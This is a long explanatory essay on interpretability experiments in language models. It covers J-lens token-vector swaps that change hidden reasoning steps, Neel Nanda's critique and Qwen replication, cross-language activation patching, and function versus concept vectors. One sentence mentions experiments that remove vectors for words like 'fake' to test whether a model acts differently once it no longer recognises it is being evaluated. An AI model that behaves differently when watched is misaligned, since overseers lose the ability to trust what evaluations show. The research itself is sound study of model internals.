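A swap is thus a form of steering along the difference between two token vectors, with a strength that depends on the activation. If the source is hardly present, the strength is close to zero and the swap does almost nothing. At double strength, the coordinates in the example become −3 and 9, so the activation has more of "ant" than it originally had of "spider". The swap also changes the score of every other token whose vector overlaps with the difference, and the main objection to these experiments concerns this side effect.

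### Changing a step the model never writes down

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", which presumably requires identifying the animal first. The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the top answer changed to "6".

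Simply pushing the model toward the swapped-in word would have made it more likely to write "ant", so that explanation fails here. The readout, at least, is not unique to Claude. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the method, describes a similar prompt run without a swap on the small open model Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" was the top word at layers 22 to 24 of 34, and words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25.

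The rhyme experiment concerns planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the swap also affected a word that the model chose before it reached the rhyme.

This result is good evidence that a J-lens vector can affect words other than its own. It is weaker evidence about concepts, because a rhyme depends on how a word sounds. To produce this result, the model would only need to plan to end the line with the string "light" and to have learned that "morning" often comes before it. The same paper also contains swaps between English words that change a Chinese answer, and other swaps that change which item the model reports having thought of.

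A systematic test used 50 two-hop factual prompts, which take two steps to answer, each with a known unspoken intermediate. Each swap replaced the intermediate with a random alternative from the same category, and it counted as a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction. The swap succeeded on 54 per cent of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A random disturbance would rarely produce one particular new answer, so these rates show that the vectors carry specific information, though it could still be about the answer rather than the intermediate.

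### When the vector already contains the answer

The vector for "ant" might overlap with the vector for "6", and the vector for "spider" with the vector for "8". Swapping the animals would then also swap some of the numbers, and the later layers wouldn't have to look up how many legs an ant has. From the simplified swap formula, the average direct change in the score of "6" relative to "8" is, to a first approximation,

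(c_spider − c_ant) · (v_6 − v_8) · (v_ant − v_spider)

where the last two brackets form an inner product. In the numerical example the first bracket is 4. If the inner product were 0.5, the swap would raise "6" by 2 relative to "8", which multiplies the odds by about seven without any reasoning about animals.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing two swaps at different depths, one between the intermediates ("spider" and "ant") and one between the answers ("8" and "6"). If swapping the intermediates worked only because it also partly swapped the answers, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap started to work a median of about 17 per cent earlier. They conclude that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

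The inference is reasonable for a typical prompt, but the comparison includes only trials in which the swap succeeded, and a median does not rule out individual prompts where the two swaps coincide. The comparison also tests for only one form of answer leakage, the answer's own J-lens vector. The vector for "ant" might contain something that later layers turn into "6" but that is neither a concept of ants nor the number itself.

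An arithmetic experiment on the same model is harder to explain away. The prompt was "(4+17)\*2+7=", for which the lens shows 21, then 42, then the answer 49, along with the word "doubled". Each of these swaps made the implied answer the model's top prediction:

| Swap | Calculation that follows from it | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

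The first two swaps insert the same vector, for 63, into the same prompt. If the vector contained an answer, it would have to contain 70 in one case and 133 in the other. The simplest explanation is that later layers add 7 to whatever replaces 42, and double whatever replaces 21 before adding 7. This is one calculation in one model, but it distinguishes the explanations more clearly than many ordinary two-hop prompts would.

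Another case in the paper makes leakage unlikely because only the prompt connects the intermediate to the answer. The model read a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, learned that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to choose again. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. When the experimenters swapped these representations between the two prompts, the choice changed from A to B in the happy case and from B to A in the sad one. "Repeat" leads to A only because of the history in the prompt, so its vector, an average over a thousand unrelated texts, is unlikely to contain A.

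Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test without a swap. They wrote sentences that hint at something without naming it, such as one that implies France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. The model had to name either the country described or a different one. If the vector for "France" only made the word more likely, removing it should make the model say "France" less often in both cases. Removing it from the later layers did this. Removing it between roughly 38 and 54 per cent of the model's depth barely affected naming the country described, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country.

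Across 63 such items, the model used the early vector to determine what not to output. A token's vector can carry information for later steps at one depth and drive the output at another. Swapping it across many layers at once may affect both roles, and a changed answer alone doesn't show which effect caused it.

### Nanda's alternative and the test on Qwen

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment on the paper. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he accepts the paper's central claim that a model keeps intermediate results in a kind of working memory, which he calls a "cognitive space". He was most persuaded by interventions on steps that appear in neither the input nor the output, including the rhyme, the choice between A and B, and the arithmetic. For the arithmetic,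 Anthropic's researchers also built vectors without the J-lens, from average differences between activations, and these changed the answer at the same depths. Nanda thinks this rules out many ways the result could be spurious.

Nanda expected a result like this before he read the paper, and he admits that he therefore needed less evidence. He reasons that a model that works in several steps must store the intermediate results somewhere, and that a consistent direction is an efficient format when many parts of the model read and write the same content. For example, when a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" before any question about the sport appears. In some texts it will later output the word, so the average Jacobian for the token "basketball" should point roughly along the direction that stores the fact. The J-lens vector would then approximate the concept, with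 errors. Nanda thinks it highly unlikely that concepts and tokens correspond one to one, and he expects the errors to matter more for interventions than for reading.

His alternative explanation of the two-hop results uses the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model may have a general direction for "Frenchness", which gives "Paris" when added to a direction for capital cities and "France" when added to a direction for countries. It could then represent in parallel that the topic is French and that the answer should be a capital, and add the two without ever identifying France as an intermediate step. Replacing "France" with "China" would swap one national theme for another, and adding the direction for capital cities would give "Beijing". This is a concrete form of the worry that a single vector could make "Beijing", "Chinese" and "yuan" all more likely,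 with the question determining which one the model outputs.

Nanda rejects this account for Claude because of the timing test. If "France" and "Paris" were both mixtures containing Frenchness, swapping either one should work about equally well at the same layers. He got different results with an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which he tested with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. The two-hop swaps at first seemed to work, though weakly. On closer examination, swapping the answer turned out to "strictly dominate" swapping the intermediate. On some of the individual prompts he inspected, the two swaps worked about equally well, as the Frenchness account predicts.

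He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are linearly related. If he is right, the rival explanation holds for those questions. An experimenter who swapped only the intermediates in Qwen would then have seen the answers shift in the expected direction and could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The quality of the lens probably doesn't explain this result. Nanda's team computed it from 25 texts instead of a thousand, but Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were nearly enough for reading intermediates and for changing the output. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compared lenses for the related model Qwen3-VL-8B. A lens computed from a single text showed the broad difference between early and late layers, and the pattern from 100 texts closely resembled the one from a thousand.

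The rhyme and arithmetic experiments also failed to replicate on Qwen. Nanda suggests that the cause may be experimental error or a less capable model. The arithmetic swaps are the best evidence against leakage, so for now that evidence comes from Claude alone. Swapping intermediates does change answers in other models. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), swaps with a related kind of vector promoted the intended answer in 27.6 to 60.9 per cent of trials, depending on the model and the variant of the method. But the two prompts in each pair asked for the same relation, so the experiment does not show whether the model could also use the swapped content to answer other questions.

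### One swap, several questions

Gurnee and colleagues tested the second premise by applying the same swap to different questions. In prompts containing "France", they swapped the vector for "France" for the vector for "China" at every position over a range of intermediate layers. The model then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four items and four questions in each category. Each question had 12 ordered pairs of items, which gives the 192 trials mentioned earlier. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101. Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, none of 48 for number words, and 34 of 96 for months and animals combined. Swaps between animals rarely succeeded, even though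 the paper's best-known example is a swap between a spider and an ant. The model had to infer the animal in that example, whereas the prompts in this test named it.

In most failures, the original answer stayed in first place and the intended one ranked lower. The failures were concentrated among items whose vector was only weakly active before the swap. The simplified formula predicts this, because the swap hardly changes the activation when the source coordinate is small. A failure on these items is weak evidence about whether the model has the concept, since the swap may have replaced very little.

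The paper offers two readings of the number result. The model may compute with small integers outside the part of the activation that J-lens vectors describe, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for the number tokens. A general mismatch is less likely, because vectors for 21, 42 and 63 worked well in the paper's arithmetic prompt. In the same prompt, swapping 4 or 17, the two given numbers that the model had to add first, had essentially no effect. The model may therefore use these vectors for numbers it works out and handle some of the numbers it reads in another way. The comparison isn't exact, since the failed trials used number words and the arithmetic used digits.

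The 42 successes with countries are strong evidence that one change can redirect several kinds of answer. But the Frenchness account is most plausible for country facts, because a vector for a national theme could make the capital, the language and the continent more likely all at once. The timing test that counts against this account used the 50 two-hop prompts, not these questions. The arithmetic swaps are hard to explain as a push toward the answer, but they involve a single calculation. The case for a replaced concept would be much stronger if one set of swaps redirected several kinds of answer and was also hard to explain as a push toward those answers.

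An experimenter could combine the two tests by comparing the scores of all the candidate answers on every question. If the vector for "China" raises all of its associated words directly, then a France-to-China swap should also raise "Beijing" when the question is about language, even though "Chinese" comes out on top. If later layers use the country to look up only what the question asks for, the swap should raise "Beijing" much more on the question about capitals than on the one about language. The top prediction alone can't distinguish these cases.

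### Spanish to French

Another experiment in the paper used short passages that never name the language they are written in. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model several questions about a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question tokens. The model answered "French" when asked for the language of the passage, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. Its answer for the word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency used before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc.

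However, when asked to continue the passage, the model kept writing fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Across eight passages, answers to questions changed in line with the swap on nearly every trial, while results on the other two tasks hardly changed. The lens showed the name of the passage's language about equally often in all the tasks, so a word's presence in the readout does not show whether the model is using it for the task.

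The model therefore had information about the language that the swap did not replace. *J-Space* infers that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for explicit reports and flexible reasoning. The location of the swap suggests that a simpler factor may also have contributed. The researchers intervened on the question and not on the passage, so the model could still attend to the Spanish text and continue it from the preceding words.

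On either explanation, the swap may have replaced a concept of Spanish, because the content was used to answer several different questions. But it did not replace everything the model knew about Spanish, since some other part of the computation still distinguished Spanish from French well enough to write one and detect the other. The second premise therefore holds when the model answers questions about the language, but not when it uses the language.

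A related experiment found the same division for numbers. The researchers gave the model a passage with lines of a fixed width and mapped every count in the forties to one in the sixties. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 65 instead of 46. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "S" instead of "F". But when it continued the passage, it broke the lines at the same place as before. The changed letter is further evidence that the swap doesn't simply push the model toward an answer, because the model still had to get from the number to its spelling.

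Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, regard the selective effect as a success. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the global workspace theory of consciousness, in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes while routine processing goes on separately. The theory predicts that a swap should change flexible behaviour and leave routine behaviour alone.

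The prediction can be tested only if someone can say beforehand which tasks are routine. Gurnee and colleagues suggest independence from J-lens content as a possible working definition of "automatic" in a language model, but acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will depend on that content. If every task unaffected by a swap counts as automatic, no result could count against the claim that the content is widely available. Before running the swap, an experimenter testing the second premise should therefore list the uses the concept ought to have, then count any that don't change as failures.

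### Whether the method only manipulates words

The method starts from tokens, so it may find only what is easy to put into words. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* argues that everything in the paper depends on a method that selects for verbalizable content, and that no control addresses this. The article is objecting to the paper's comparison with consciousness, but a similar concern applies to concepts. Vectors chosen for their effect on the model's output may mislead us about what the model computes.

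Nanda raises a more specific worry about experiments in which the model writes a long response after the intervention. Some of these remove vectors for words such as "fake" to test whether a model behaves differently when it no longer recognises that it is being evaluated. Nanda's "boring hypothesis" is that the intervention only makes the model less likely to write those words, and that their absence then affects the rest of the response. This objection is weaker against the two-hop swaps, because those experiments measured only the next token and the swapped word appeared nowhere in the text.

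Gurnee and colleagues also ran a control that does not start from a token. For each intermediate, such as China, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied it through different cues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all intermediates and split the resulting direction into two parts. The first part was a combination of up to 25 J-lens vectors with positive weights. Activations of this form make up what they call the J-space. This part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, and the second part was the remainder.

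Across 90 two-hop prompts, swapping only the J-space part produced the intended answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 60 per cent for swapping the raw token vectors and 28 per cent for swapping the much larger remainder. So a direction built from many descriptions of a country has most of its effect through the part that token vectors can describe, which makes it less likely that the original swaps worked through some peculiarity of a single word. But that part is a sum of vectors for related words, so it could still contain a general national theme like the one Nanda describes.

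A sum of word vectors also can't express every kind of content. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space encodes who did what to whom, using pairs of sentences in which the roles differ. In Qwen3.6-27B, a simple classifier identified the roles with 98.9 per cent accuracy from the full activation and 98.4 per cent from the part outside the J-space. Its accuracy from the J-space part was 58.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 64.3 per cent for a random subspace of the same size. Two Gemma models showed the same pattern. For "the spider ate the ant", the J-space might therefore contain both animals but not which one ate the other, and the swap formula has no term for that relation.

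In at least one task, the content that determines the answer lies outside the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a model's decision to accept or not, with swaps at the position of a certificate in the prompt. The lens readout there included words that look relevant to the decision, such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead". Yet swapping only the J-space part, even with up to 200 J-lens vectors, left the acceptance rate between 45.0 and 46.7 per cent, almost exactly its original value. Swapping the remainder reduced the rate to zero, as did swapping the whole activation. A random change of equal size in the remainder reduced it only to 35 per cent, so disruption alone doesn't explain the drop to zero. A researcher who tested only the words in the readout would have concluded that the certificate's content at that position didn't affect the decision.

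## Whether the effect survives a change of language or format

Translating a prompt changes nearly all of its tokens but keeps its meaning, so it is the most direct test of the third premise, that a swap's effect survives changes of form. If the premise holds, a France-to-China swap should also make the model answer "北京" when the prompt is in Chinese. Changing the format is a similar test, because a multiple-choice question about capitals has the same content as an open one but requires the model to answer with a letter.

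A French prompt would hardly test the running example, since "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French. A Chinese prompt is a stricter test because Chinese shares no words or letters with English.

An experimenter can build a swap in one language and apply it in another, or copy an activation from a prompt in one language into a prompt in another. Either intervention clearly succeeds when the content of the answer follows the inserted activation while its language or format still follows the prompt that received it.

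### Patching between translation prompts

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B prompts containing five translated word pairs and a sixth word to translate. They then patched activations from a source prompt into a target prompt that differed in both the word and the languages. For example, the source prompt asked for the Italian for a German word meaning "book", and the target prompt for the Chinese for a French word meaning "lemon". After a patch, the model could answer with either meaning in either output language. For each possible answer, they summed the first-token probabilities of all accepted translations, and they made sure that no token counted towards two answers.

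They first copied the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time. The results over 200 pairs of prompts followed this pattern:

| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the patch changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. At that depth, the last position already held the instruction to answer in Italian but had not yet received information about the book from the word's own position. But Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall in which the content came before the language.

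To change the meaning but keep the language, they moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated and overwrote the activation there at a chosen layer and all later ones. When the patch began at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". It can't have copied that word from the source prompt, which contained only German and Italian.

Two accounts fit this result. On one, the activation for a word is a sum of two independent parts,

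z(word) = z(concept) + z(language)

and the concept part is the same in every language. On the other, the model has only entangled contents such as "book in German", together with a separate procedure for each pair of languages. Inserting "book in German" would then trigger the German-to-Chinese procedure.

Dumas and colleagues distinguished the accounts by averaging. If the parts are independent, the average over k languages is

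z(concept) + (1/k) · [z(language 1) + … + z(language k)]

so the concept survives intact and only the language part becomes a blend. If they are entangled, the average mixes several different contents, and no procedure for a particular pair of languages should handle it well. The researchers averaged activations for the same concept from prompts with five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and inserted the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The correct Chinese word became more likely than it was with a single source. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such improvement, so the gain did not come merely from smoothing out differences between prompts. The result also held in Llama 2 70B and in models from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen and Aya families.

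In this version of the test, Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so the average included the activation of the Chinese word itself. Some of the improvement may have come from that.

This objection applies less to a second experiment, in which the researchers inserted averaged activations into prompts asking the model for a dictionary definition. They used a separate model to measure how close each definition was in meaning to a reference definition. The definitions scored about as well as, or better than, those the model wrote from prompts containing the word itself. For definitions in English and French, the average included no activations from the language of the definition. The experiment also showed that the model could use the inserted content to define a word as well as to translate it.

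The patches replaced everything at the word's position, so they don't show which part of the activation was independent of language. The test words were also simple, and the definition experiment used only things one can picture. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Antonyms in English, French and Chinese

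Interventions on smaller parts of the activation give similar results. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They changed one part of the problem at a time by intervening on features, the units of a second network trained to reproduce the model's internal computations.

Suppressing the features for antonyms and activating those for synonyms made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give an antonym of "hot", again in the right language. The replacement features came from English prompts in both cases. Replacing a set of early-layer features that indicate the language of the text changed only the language of the answer.

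The change from "small" to "hot" is the most informative of these. The model produced the opposite of "hot" in three languages, so later layers must have combined the new content with the request for an antonym. A vector that only pushed the model toward the inserted word and its translations would have made it produce "hot" itself.

The change from antonym to synonym is harder to interpret, because the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength. The effect appeared at about four times the normal strength in all three languages, which suggests that the features feed into the same process in each. But activity that strong might also affect the model in a way that ordinary prompts never do.

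*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a related swap with J-lens vectors. The prompt asked in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), and the model answered 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers the lens also showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing the vectors defined by these English tokens with those for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to 长 ("long").

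Neel Nanda, in his review of the paper, worries that this kind of result could be spurious. He expects that the vectors for a word and its translation are similar and differ mainly by a direction for the language. Suppose that this is exactly true:

v(big) = b + e and v(大) = b + c

v(long) = l + e and v(长) = l + c

Here b and l stand for the two meanings, e for English and c for Chinese. A swap acts along the difference between two vectors, and in that difference the language cancels:

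v(long) − v(big) = l − b = v(长) − v(大)

The English swap would then be the same intervention as swapping the two Chinese answers directly. Nanda also suspects that English words may rank highly in the readout simply because their vectors are longer, but he doesn't think the paper's main claims depend on this.

His worry threatens the first premise more than the third. The third premise requires a content that stays the same across languages, and the shared component b would be one. But b might do nothing except make every word for "big" more likely, which would count against the first premise. The example doesn't rule this out, because "big" is already the answer to the question and only needs translating. In the spider example, by contrast, the model still had to get from the animal to the number of its legs. It would help to compare the depths at which the English swap and a direct swap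 of 大 for 长 start to work, as the same paper did for two-hop questions.

### When languages share only part of a content

"Book" and "small" have close equivalents in most languages, but other concepts may vary more between languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted a direction from Qwen3-32B for each of 31 languages. Each direction runs from the model's average activation while it plays other characters to its average activation while it answers as its usual assistant self.

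Subtracting two averages from the same language gave a different direction in each language. If activations were simply a concept part plus a language part, the subtraction should have removed the language part and left the same direction every time. The cosine similarity to the English direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent extractions in the same language had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, and the usual correction for that much noise would raise the Swahili figure only to about 0.41.

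The similarity increased with a language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. This share is a rough measure of how much training text exists in the language. Chinese was an exception, at 0.621 despite its large share.

The content may have changed along with the language, so this is not a pure test of form. The model fully played a character in 82 per cent of its responses in languages with a lot of text, and in 38 per cent in those with little. Yoo and colleagues used only the fully successful responses for the characters, but the model may still behave differently as an assistant in Swahili than in English. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that a direction found in English represents the same thing in every language. A swap that works in French and Spanish might work poorly in Swahili, and the claim about what it replaced would then have to be limited to the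 languages where it works.

### Heads that copy tokens and heads that carry meanings

A model can also use a word's form and its meaning at the same time. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studies how models repeat text from earlier in the prompt. Earlier research had found induction heads, which are attention heads that look up the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token and make it more likely to come next. This works for any string, including nonsense. But a model could also copy "waxwing" as a whole word, even though one tokenizer splits it into "w", "ax" and "wing".

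Feucht and colleagues used activation patching to find heads of the second sort. They took a prompt in which a series of tokens ending in a word like "waxwing" occurs twice, and copied the output of one head into a prompt in which the first occurrence was missing. They applied the patch just before the word begins and measured the probability of its second token, "ax". A head that raises this probability likely carries information about more than the next token. As a check, they repeated the measurement with random tokens in place of the word, and the largest effects were at most a third as big. To find the heads that copy single tokens, they used random sequences and measured the probability of the next token.

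The rankings of token-copying heads and concept-copying heads had little overlap. Token-copying heads attend to the next token, while concept-copying heads attend to the end of the next word, where models tend to gather information about the whole word. "Concept" here means a word or a name, which is narrower than content that many computations can use.

Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group by replacing its outputs with their averages over ordinary text. The prompts contained a list of ten items, followed by a second list that repeated or transformed the first. In Llama 2 7B the results were:

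| Task | Without the concept-copying heads | Without the token-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | unaffected | fails |
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | much less accurate | largely unaffected |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |

Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B gave similar results, while those for removing the token-copying heads in Pythia 6.9B were less clear.

After Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-copying heads from Llama 2 7B, the model paraphrased a sentence they asked it to repeat. It changed "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". After the same intervention, Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a more compact expression with the same purpose. They compare this to deep dyslexia, in which people with a brain injury can understand what a written word means but can't read its letters. For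 example, one patient read "canary" as "parrot".

In the last row of the table, English copying survives either ablation because each group of heads can do the job alone. Success on such a task in a swap experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model used the word or its meaning. Translation and copying nonsense can distinguish the two, because each task depends mainly on one group of heads.

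Patching between languages supports the same division. Feucht and colleagues copied the outputs of the 80 strongest concept-copying heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then produced the word from the Spanish prompt, such as "child", in Chinese. They also patched function-vector heads, a different group that passes information to later layers about which task a prompt's examples demonstrate. When they copied these heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

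The division between concept-copying and token-copying heads isn't perfect. For single-token words, the ablations separated translation from verbatim copying less clearly, and token-copying heads may help with meaning. In both Llama models, the head with the highest score for copying concepts was also the strongest function-vector head.

### Arbitrary labels for an answer

A change of format can alter the link between an answer and its word more drastically than translation does. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, used tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The worked examples in some prompts used the labels "true" and "false", while those in other prompts used "cat" for true and "dog" for false, so the model had to learn what these labels meant from the examples.

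The researchers copied the activation at the last position from a true/false prompt whose answer was "true" into a cat/dog prompt whose answer was "dog". The two prompts asked about different pairs of sentences. The model should output "true" if the patch moved the word, and "cat" if it moved the judgement and the receiving prompt supplied the word for it. In Gemma 7B, "cat" was most common when the patch was at layers 18 to 20. At the last layer, the patch would only have replaced the output word.

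The source prompt does not link the judgement to cats, so a push toward a particular word cannot explain the result. With only two labels, however, a patch that merely scrambled the judgement would produce "cat" about half the time, so Tao and colleagues counted a rate of 70 per cent as adequate and 90 per cent as very strong. They also compared each rate with a baseline in which both prompts used "true" and "false". If the rates were close, they concluded that the model used the same process whatever the labels. They found support for a shared process in four models, and also on sentiment and topic classification.

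The experiment separates an inferred answer from the word that expresses it, but doesn't establish how specific the answer is. The patch may have transferred the judgement that one sentence follows from the other, or just a general "yes". Patching from a sentiment prompt into a cat/dog prompt about sentences would help distinguish the two possibilities.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

So far, the content that changed the answer also seemed largely independent of its form. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that content can have one of these properties without the other. They studied seven relations between words that a model has to infer from examples: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each relation appeared in three formats, which were open questions in English, open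 questions in another language (usually French), and multiple choice in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models.

The researchers ranked each model's attention heads in two ways, the first by causal effect. They took corrupted prompts whose examples no longer show a relation, such as "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?". They then inserted a head's average output from intact antonym prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer, "Dirty", became. Adding the outputs of the top few heads gives a function vector, which earlier research had often treated as a representation of the relation itself.

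The second ranking scored heads without any intervention. For each head, the researchers computed how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then checked whether pairs with the same relation were more similar than other pairs, regardless of format. They call the summed outputs of the top-ranked heads a concept vector.

The rankings shared very few heads. The last column gives the overlap one would expect if both lists of 100 were random, which follows from the number of heads in each model:

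| Model | Shared heads in the top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The longer lists overlap roughly three or more times as much as chance predicts, so the two properties are related. But the heads that most influence the answer are not the ones that represent a relation most consistently.

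Function vectors grouped mainly by format. For the same relation, the vector from open questions was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple choice. Having to answer with a letter instead of a word doesn't fully explain this, because the multiple-choice vectors still formed their own group when the model had to answer with a word. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but also kept some trace of the format.

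Opiełka and colleagues show what this means in practice with a prompt that contains three examples of antonyms, then two of translation from English to French, and then the word "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49 per cent to "sa", the start of the French translation, and 2 per cent to the antonym "sweet". They then added a vector for "antonym" to the residual stream. The tokens that gained most, in percentage points, were:

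| Source of the antonym vector | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". Answers in the multiple-choice prompts begin with the bracket. An experimenter with only the first row would have concluded that both vectors stood for the antonym relation. In terms of proportionality, the function vector is closer to scarlet than to red, because its effect depends on the relation as it appears in one format.

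Such a mixture can show a strong causal effect under patching. When the source and target prompts have the same format, information about the format doesn't harm the answer and may even help. A head that outputs something like "give an English antonym" leaves less for later layers to work out than one that contributes only "antonym", so it might well get a higher score. Choosing the direction with the largest effect in a single format could therefore favour directions that depend on that format.

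The right angles between function vectors also limit how much they can have in common. Suppose each one is the sum of a relation part r and a format part f, all at right angles, and that the format parts have the same length. The cosine similarity between two formats is then

|r|² / (|r|² + |f|²)

If r and f were equally long, this would be 0.5. A value near zero means that r is much shorter than f, or that there is no common part. Opiełka and colleagues think there is no common part, at least none that a linear method could find, and describe function vectors as encoding something like "antonym in multiple-choice format".

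Their own patching between formats suggests that head outputs may share a small component across formats. A short component adds little to cosine similarity, but later layers may still rely heavily on it. In Llama 3.1 70B, inserting a head's output from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open questions in English raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23. Patching from French to English raised it by up to 0.41. Patching from open questions to multiple choice raised it by at most 0.02, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer also requires the model to compare the options. In every combination of formats, the most effective heads included some of the original function-vector heads and none of the top concept-vector heads.

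Concept vectors had smaller effects when the source format matched the prompt, but their effects varied less across formats. In all four models, the probabilities of all possible next tokens depended less on the source format when concept vectors were used for steering.

A further test used Spanish prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into English. Concept vectors from English antonym prompts pushed the model toward the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" ("dead") for "vivo" ("alive"). The vector apparently strengthened the relation, while the prompt determined the language. Both results are expected if the effect survives a change of language. In the original test, by contrast, function vectors from Spanish prompts made French answers more likely, almost as much as function vectors from French prompts did.

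Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They could strengthen a relation that was already influencing the answer but could not introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept-vector heads may detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which carry it out, or they may belong to a backup mechanism that isn't normally needed. Their method selected heads that distinguish all seven relations at once, so it could have missed a head that represents only antonyms, even if that head did so consistently and had a large effect.

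These results may differ from those of the translation experiments because the tasks differ. A model needs some link between the German and Chinese words for "book" to translate one into the other, and a shared representation of their meaning is an efficient link. But it can complete a list of English antonyms with a mechanism that works only for English lists. Whether a swap still works after a change of language or format may therefore depend on what the model was doing with the content, and a result for the names of objects may not hold for relations between words.

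## Concepts that take several tokens, and words with several meanings

Translation separates a concept from its word by changing the language. The two can also be separated within English, because a concept may take several tokens to write and a token may have several meanings. Both cases are hard to handle with J-lens vectors, since each vector corresponds to a single token, but they allow tests that swapping "France" for "China" does not.

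### How a model assembles a word

A model that receives "error" as "err" and "or" has to combine the fragments before it can use the word. Busigin and Pinter traced this process in Llama 2 7B in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026). They took English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and ran each one both whole and split in two. They then measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last fragment and at the whole word, near the end of the model. A value close to 1 means that the model has rebuilt the word. The model rebuilt "poor" from "po" and "or" (0.91) but not "error" from "err" and "or" (0.48).

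When a model fails to combine a word's tokens, its predictions also change. After "ad" and "vanced", it predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the whole word "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft", apparently because it processes the "d" as the start of a new word.

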